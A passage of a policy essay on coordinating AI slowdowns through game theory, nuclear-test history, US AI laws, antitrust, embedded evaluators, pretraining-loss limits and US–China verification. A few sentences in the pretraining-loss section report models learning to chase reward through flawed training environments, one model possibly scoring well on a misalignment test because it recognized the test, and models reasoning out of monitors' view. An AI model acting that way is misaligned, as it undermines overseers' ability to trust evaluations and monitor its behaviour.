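Irving denies that a company's promise to pause if others do is strictly easier to obtain than a commitment to pause alone. A company that makes a conditional promise must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. He is right that a simple order to stop training is easier to carry out. But his own plan has the same problem, because a company that pauses on a trial basis must eventually decide whether others have followed. A condition that an outside evaluator can check, such as whether a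 named rival has begun a training run, would help with either approach.

Larger groups must also decide how many members need to sign. Suppose ten developers decide independently and each is 90 percent likely to sign. A contract that requires all ten takes effect 35 percent of the time, while one that requires seven takes effect 99 percent of the time. But the looser contract allows up to three developers to free ride.

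Some treaties reduce the risk of moving first with minimum-participation clauses, which keep a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it limits. A country that ratified early therefore knew it would not have to cut back while most large users carried on as before. The treaty entered into force on January 1, 1989.

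An AI agreement could count computing power in the same way, because ten small developers matter less than one large one. But such a clause can make a single large player indispensable. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only once countries responsible for 55 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it needed Russia's ratification, which came only in late 2004. If one company controlled a large share of the computing power used for frontier training, it could extract concessions or block the agreement.

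### Nuclear testing from 1958 to 1963

The nuclear powers tried both methods during the Cold War. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued. It had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping, while the United States would have given up a great deal. A government that planned to keep testing could have made the same offer. The United States and Britain went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn.

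In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped testing. The suspension would begin on October 31, when treaty negotiations were due to start. Britain joined. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped. Eisenhower could have treated those tests as a breach, but he kept to the suspension, and the three countries went almost three years without a nuclear test.

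The nuclear test moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors, and its terms loosened over time. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. Then France, an American ally that had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and continued testing. The Soviet government complained that the West was benefiting from these tests. On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, it announced that it would resume its own.

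The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, and must have prepared for them during the moratorium. The United States tested underground within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy said that year that his country would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium", and that laboratories could not keep their best scientists ready for experiments that might never take place. Keeping staff ready is a serious difficulty for any pause that depends on the ability to resume, including Irving's, although a company that still trains smaller models would lose less of its skill.

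Mistrust was only part of the reason for the collapse. The Soviet Union had new weapons to test and wanted to show strength over Berlin, so its payoff from testing had probably risen. A commitment conditional only on its rivals' conduct would not have prevented that increase.

Kennedy returned to a conditional offer in a speech at American University on June 10, 1963. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". If the Soviet Union had tested, the United States could have resumed at once. On July 2, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the idea of a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and finished in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and took effect in October, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified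 it.

Kennedy's offer may have contributed only modestly to the treaty. Both superpowers had completed long series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so the United States gave up little by making it. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. But Kennedy stated plainly what would keep the United States from testing, and the treaty put both countries under the same obligation at the same time.

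The treaty also avoided some of the moratorium's weaknesses. It covered tests that countries could detect from far away, and it needed only three governments to take effect. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years, but the three original parties kept to the ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also bans underground tests, requires ratification by 44 named countries and has never entered into force.

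The narrower agreement let testing move underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. An AI agreement that limited only the release of models would carry a similar risk. It would be easier to reach because rivals could easily see a breach, but companies could continue to race with models they used only internally.

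## Companies under one government

A government can punish any company in its country that breaks a limit. A penalty makes racing less attractive to each company and gives each one a reason to expect restraint from the others.

Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty f on any developer that races. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of having to bear it, so a 10 percent chance of losing 5 counts as 0.5. With the payoffs in the running example, racing is now worth 2 + p − f, while restraint is still worth 4p. The critical belief becomes

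p* = (2 − f) / 3

The table compares this with the prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone brings 5. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Expected penalty | Trust required in the stag hunt | Trust required in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Racing is always better |
| 0.5 | 50% | Racing is always better |
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

In the stag hunt, even a small penalty lowers the trust needed for restraint, and a penalty above 2 makes restraint the best move whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty below 1 does not change the best move.

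The effect of a modest penalty also depends on what developers already expect. A developer that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back gets 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so a penalty of 0.5 is enough to make it hold back too. A developer that is only 30 percent confident gets 1.2 from restraint and 2.3 from racing, so it will race unless the penalty is at least 1.1. A well-publicized penalty may do more than this, because each developer knows that its rival also has less to gain from racing. A penalty does less when ten independent developers must all hold back. In that case, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the reliability required of each only from 96 to 93 percent.

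In a stag hunt between two developers, a law that penalizes only one of them can be enough to make both show restraint. If A faces a penalty above 2 for racing and B knows it, B can count on A's restraint and does better by restraining too (a payoff of 4, against 3 for racing). In the prisoner's dilemma, B would race even if A restrained itself.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53, the first American law aimed at the safety of frontier models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

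SB 53 turns some of the companies' voluntary safety policies into legal duties, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. A company may still rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the framework rules cover. The fine alone would hardly affect a decision to race. The disclosures may matter more, because rivals, customers and legislators can learn from them what a company has promised and when something has gone wrong.

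New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. States that regulate separately could undercut one another, since each may fear that strict rules will drive AI companies elsewhere. But moving does little to help a developer avoid a state's rules if they apply to the models available to its residents. Hochul had the New York bill reworked to resemble California's, so the two states' laws now reinforce each other.

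The larger threat to these laws is federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Supporters argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit makes enforcement less certain and so lowers the expected penalty. Pre-emption would increase assurance if Congress replaced the state laws with a national limit at least as strong. Without a replacement, developers would lose the little assurance the state laws provide.

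The state laws may also miss the models that matter most. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's internal data, quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York use that figure as their threshold. Anthropic has wanted to lower it to 10^25 since June, but that would only postpone the problem if developers keep finding ways to train with less computing power. According to Epoch AI, methods such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, can also improve a model without being included in the usual count of training operations.

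### What Washington has done

The June 2 executive order invites developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Under the procedure described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

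Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

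Keeping a model off the market is a much larger penalty than a $1 million fine, but the power to do so gives developers little assurance if they cannot predict its use. The order sets no public standard for designating a model, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. It is also unclear what the government is punishing. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) notes that Anthropic had refused to remove protections from its technology despite pressure to do so. If companies think they are more likely to be penalized for disobedience than for dangerous models, the penalty does not encourage restraint.

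On September 29, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) counts six companies, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the meeting. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and supervision by the board. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

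The accord goes further than the executives' declarations two weeks earlier, because audits could produce evidence that rivals can use. But its signatories agreed to check their own safety controls and did not agree to slow down. The accord also leaves out Amazon, whose open-weight model was only about six months behind the frontier in December.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further than any of these measures. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the definition of a precursor would cover existing systems. A strict, credible ban could make restraint the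 best move for every American developer, regardless of what it expected the others to do. The bill has not passed, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect | Binding, with fines up to $1 million per violation | None |
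| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Binding | None |
| June executive order | In effect | Voluntary for developers, though officials have blocked models by other means | Up to 30 days of early government access |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 29 | None | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not passed | None unless enacted | Pause and ban |

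Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a federal AI law more likely. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a binding limit would then need many Republican votes.

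### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on a limit themselves, even if they all want one. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without considering whether they had good effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and would probably judge a shared safety test this way. An agreement to delay new models or slow their improvement looks more like a restriction of output, and it is uncertain how a court would treat it.

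Good intentions are not a reliable antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it depended on competition itself being harmful, which is for Congress to decide. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous. A better defense might be that a common test lets customers buy safer products, but this supports a testing standard more easily than a limit on progress.

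A convicted company can face a fine of $100 million or more, and an executive can face ten years in prison. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses. Even a small chance of such a case reduces the value of mutual restraint. If the legal risk lowers the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 3.5, the critical belief rises from 2/3 to 4/5. If it lowers the payoff by 1 or more, the game is no longer a stag hunt, because racing is at least as good as restraint even when a company is sure its rival will hold back.

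Public promises carry some risk too. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis had said on a public earnings call how its prices would depend on what the rival did. A promise to pause if named competitors pause is conditional in the same way. An enforcer may treat it differently because it concerns safety rather than prices, but a company's lawyers would probably still object to the specific promises that rivals would find most convincing.

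The government could reduce the antitrust risk in several ways. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a planned agreement, but customers and state governments could still sue. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. Congress could also create an exemption for AI safety, preferably a narrow one that covers tests and capability limits but not prices, wages or customers.

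Permission makes an agreement lawful but doesn't make anyone keep it, so it might be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. A law that sets the same limit for every developer, with a penalty for breaking it, could work in both games, and the companies would not need to negotiate with one another. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a law. The employees who asked the government in July for tools to slow down therefore chose a legally safer route than a pact between their employers.

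### Evaluators inside the companies

A penalty works only if someone can detect racing, and much of it would be hidden. Anthropic's internal data, released on December 4, include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released, scored 179.4. Rivals that watched only public releases would have missed this 6.9-point gain, which was larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

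Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They could examine internal models, talk to staff and see whether a training run had begun. After Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded evaluators, the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei.

Suppose B is 60 percent confident that A will restrain, and evaluators announce that they have found no violation. B's confidence reaches the required two thirds if the evaluators had at least a 25 percent chance of catching a developer that was racing. If B starts at 30 percent, that chance must be about 79 percent. Imperfect inspection can therefore be enough when companies nearly trust each other, but evaluators need nearly full access when the companies are hostile.

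Redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic make outsiders less confident that evaluators would catch violations. Suppose B thinks that evaluators with full access would catch 90 percent of violations, but the redactions leave it only 50 percent sure that the evaluators saw the relevant data. B should then count on a detection rate of 45 percent. That is still enough if B starts at 60 percent confidence, but far too little if it starts at 30 percent.

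Companies have legitimate reasons to redact. Publishing a better training method would speed up the rivals that a limit is meant to slow down, and sharing detailed plans with competitors could raise antitrust questions. SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Evaluators could also publish answers to a few questions fixed in advance, such as whether the company has trained a model above the limit. Rivals would not need to see the evidence if they trusted that the evaluators had seen it. That trust depends on who pays the evaluators and whether the company can dismiss them or edit their conclusions.

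### A limit based on pretraining loss

Evaluators also need a limit to check. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing one on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as someone guessing a coin toss.

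*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Companies would adopt the limits individually, which might reduce the antitrust risk, though a court could still infer an agreement from their discussions.

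Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, does not reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before the later and possibly riskier stages of training. It can also reveal sudden changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

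Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures too. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table shows four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's index.

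| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

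Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It might change the last phase of pretraining, for example, or train toward a slightly different goal. Customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. Lowering a score for finished capabilities is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about how capable its product is.

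The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to pursue reward in unwanted ways. The company links some recent incidents to flawed environments. It also ran an automated test of misaligned behavior on four models that had gone through the same training after pretraining. Lower scores are better, and the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

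The first objection is the strongest, since the table shows that loss and capability don't always move together. The evidence for the third is much weaker. It comes from four models at one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect that awareness. OpenAI also has a reason to worry about pretraining. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

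Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would leave fewer ways around the limit. But a single number has an advantage in a stag hunt, because everyone can see whether a company has crossed it. With four measures, companies could argue about which one counts. A sensible compromise would be to set a separate limit for each measure, so that crossing any of them triggers a review.

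Any shared limit would also need a shared test. OpenAI's losses come from its own code and are not comparable with Anthropic's, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for the November model. An outside body could keep a secret collection of text and measure every company's models on it. It would have to test internal models too. Anthropic already had an internal model stronger than Fable 5.2 in September, so a limit set at Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 would have come too late.

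*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites another difficulty that Anthropic raised: companies could spend a pause in pretraining looking for better training methods, then jump ahead when it ended. A limit on loss would delay the next model, but companies could continue the research behind it.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of November 30 would turn some of these ideas into law. According to Stanton, he wants legislation with five elements:

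1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under rules that guard against arbitrary decisions.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
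4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle is stricter than anything the United States has enacted, because it covers models that never reach the public. Amodei justifies compulsion by arguing that one unsafe company could endanger everyone, even if all the others operate safely. If he is right, safety depends on the least careful developer, and voluntary restraint will probably collapse, as effort did in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups.

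He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

The waiting period is the most concrete of Amodei's proposals. He suggests 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested 60-day and 14-day waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two.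 The result depends on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but the mechanism is plausible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise almost worthless and wants companies to stop.

Despite these criticisms, the waiting period could help build trust. An evaluator with access to a company's systems could check whether researchers were using a new model, and because the wait is short, a company would lose little if a rival cheated. Companies that kept to 14 days would have some reason to expect that they could keep to 60. But a rule that delays superintelligence by four months cannot replace the fifth principle, for which Amodei has given no number.

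### Who gains from a limit

A common objection to regulation is that it protects the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, should not decide how fast everyone else may go. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, but he is proposing the rules for his own industry.

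Whether a limit favors the leaders depends on its form. A ceiling on capability lets trailing companies catch up until they reach it. A cap on each company's rate of progress preserves the existing order, since followers are not allowed to move faster than the leader. Amodei's fifth principle could mean either. Followers are much more likely to accept a ceiling, while a leader would prefer a cap on speed. Fixed compliance costs also favor large companies, which can easily afford audits and evaluators, while a new company may not be able to. This is a good reason to exempt developers far from the frontier. SB 53 does so by applying its framework rules only above a revenue threshold, though revenue is a crude measure of danger, since a small company with an efficient training method might have the most capable model in the country.

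The hardest objection concerns China. If American companies held themselves to half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their pace, they would give up six months of a lead that Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. He proposes to protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centers and preventing the theft or copying of models. Such measures might slow China enough to allow a few months of caution, but no American lead could cover the many years that Lifland considers necessary. On that view, a domestic law can assure each American company that the others will slow down too, but still leave the country in a race with China.

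## Countries without a common authority

Congress could bind every American developer to the same limit, but no court could make the United States and China keep an agreement. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked how countries in this position manage to cooperate. He began with Rousseau's hunt and added a difficulty the hunters do not have: a government that trusts its rival today cannot know who will lead that country in ten years, so it prepares for the worst. The rival sees the preparations but not the reasons, and makes preparations of its own. This is the security dilemma, in which much of what a country does to protect itself makes other countries less safe, even if none of them wants a war.

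Jervis argued that some countries escape the dilemma. Their chances depend on what they could gain by exploiting a cooperative rival (T in the running example), what they would suffer if the rival exploited them (S), and whether they can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

### What a country could win or lose

The gain from exploiting a rival depends on whether a temporary lead in AI could become lasting dominance. James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's collection, doubts that a lead could give lasting dominance over a country with nuclear weapons. The leader could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect their controls from outside networks. If Fearon is right, T is smaller and S is larger than advocates of racing assume, and both make restraint easier. But Karl Mueller points out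 in the same collection that governments act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike may still race or attack.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal chases the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of guessing. Governments can make themselves less vulnerable without threatening anyone, for example by protecting power grids and hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A lead in AI also provides a margin for error, but only to the leading country.

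### Telling defense from offense

If countries can distinguish defensive from offensive weapons, those with peaceful aims can recognize one another, and they get some warning when another country prepares to attack. They can also agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis combined this factor with whether attack or defense has the advantage.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
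|---|---|---|
| **Hard to tell apart** | The most dangerous case, since even peaceful countries must prepare to strike | Countries alarm one another, but all can still be fairly secure |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Peaceful countries can recognize one another, but aggressors may still attack | The safest case |

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair or exploit them, and the same data center can train a medical model or a military one. It is less clear whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage. Attackers need to find only one flaw, but a developer that tests its model before release can help defenders repair many flaws first.

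Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could not monitor military AI without seeing a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, perhaps through special hardware or watermarks that inspectors could check. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This could work for weapons already in use, but it would be less useful for limiting frontier development, because a general-purpose model may be dangerous before anyone adapts it for war.

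### What verification changes

Verification means checking whether others are keeping to an agreed limit. In the running example, a country that restrains alone gets 0 because it discovers too late that its rival has been racing. Suppose early warning lets it respond in time to recover part of the loss, so that S rises from 0 to 1. The critical belief then falls from 2/3 to

(2 − 1) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 1)) = 1/2

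Early warning may also reduce what the cheater gains, since it has less time alone in front. If T falls from 3 to 2, the critical belief becomes

(2 − 1) / ((4 − 2) + (2 − 1)) = 1/3

A country that needed to be 67 percent confident in its rival now needs only 33 percent. But inspections also expose secrets. If that lowers the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 3.5, the required confidence rises to 40 percent, still far below the original 67.

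Inspectors will not catch every violation. Let d be the chance that they catch one early enough for the other country to start racing at no disadvantage, in which case both countries get 2. Otherwise, the original payoffs apply. The table also shows the prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone brings 5. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of early detection | Trust required in the stag hunt | Trust required in the prisoner's dilemma |
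|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Racing is always better |
| 25% | 55% | Racing is always better |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

Once the chance of detecting defection exceeds one in three, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Verification between countries can therefore have some of the effect that a penalty has within a country, as long as the injured country can and will respond. It doesn't have this effect if detection comes after a rival has gained a decisive lead.

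### How inspectors could check a limit

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with computing power, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) reviews ten methods. Some, such as satellite imagery and analysis of energy use or customs records, need no cooperation from the country being monitored, while others, such as inspections of data centers and chip factories, need its consent.

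Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could register each chip at the factory and track its location. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could then learn what the chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally store a trace of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would compare that record with traces from a random sample of chips.

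Inspectors would need to check only a fairly small sample of chips. If a country secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those 1,000. This calculation does not cover unregistered chips, which a country could smuggle in or make itself. To find those, inspectors would have to look for the data centers that house them. Large data centers are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, but a country could spread the work over several smaller sites or pass off a forbidden run as ordinary commercial computing.

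Whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors do not know to look for. If 200 people know about a forbidden project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If severe punishment lowers each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the figure falls to 18 percent. Whistleblowing would therefore probably expose American violations more reliably than Chinese ones, and an agreement that relied on it would leave the United States less sure of China's compliance than China would be of American compliance.

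Better algorithms weaken all checks based on computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 5,000 in three years. If the requirement instead fell sixfold a year, the model would take fewer than 500. A hidden data center that is harmless now could then break the limit, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting smaller sites. Some of Anthropic's frontier models have already stayed below the threshold in California's law. Measuring what finished models can do would help, but inspectors would first have to find the models.

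### A promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on a promise alone. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

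The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

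The United States ended its offensive program in 1969, before the treaty existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were still making such weapons in secret. He changed his mind only after touring former American facilities in December 1991. American restraint had failed to reassure people on the Soviet side for two decades because they had no way to check it. Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet program, since Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, but inspections would have made the program harder to hide and removed one of its justifications.

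American restraint lasted through this deception partly because being cheated seemed unlikely to do much harm. President Nixon's government believed that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. A country that thought AI could take away its nuclear deterrent would worry more about whether a rival would keep its promise.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would endanger defensive research and commercial secrets. AI companies and governments are likely to raise the same objections. Violations may be easier to detect in AI for now, because a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, whereas a frontier data center is hard to hide when it needs as much electricity as a small city. But once someone has trained a model, a copy fits on a few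 storage drives, so a limit on training is much easier to check than a ban on possessing or using a model.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI without agreeing to limit it. Their officials discussed it at trade talks in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

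President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later produced a formal agreement. The table compares the two governments' texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
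| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For super intelligence incidents | For AI incidents |
| Limit on development | None | None |

The US and Chinese texts match closely on substance. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text did not use it. The discrepancy is small, though it hardly helps trust if two governments publish different accounts of which term they agreed to use.

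More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that what each side would have to tell the other is also unclear. As of November 17, the two governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

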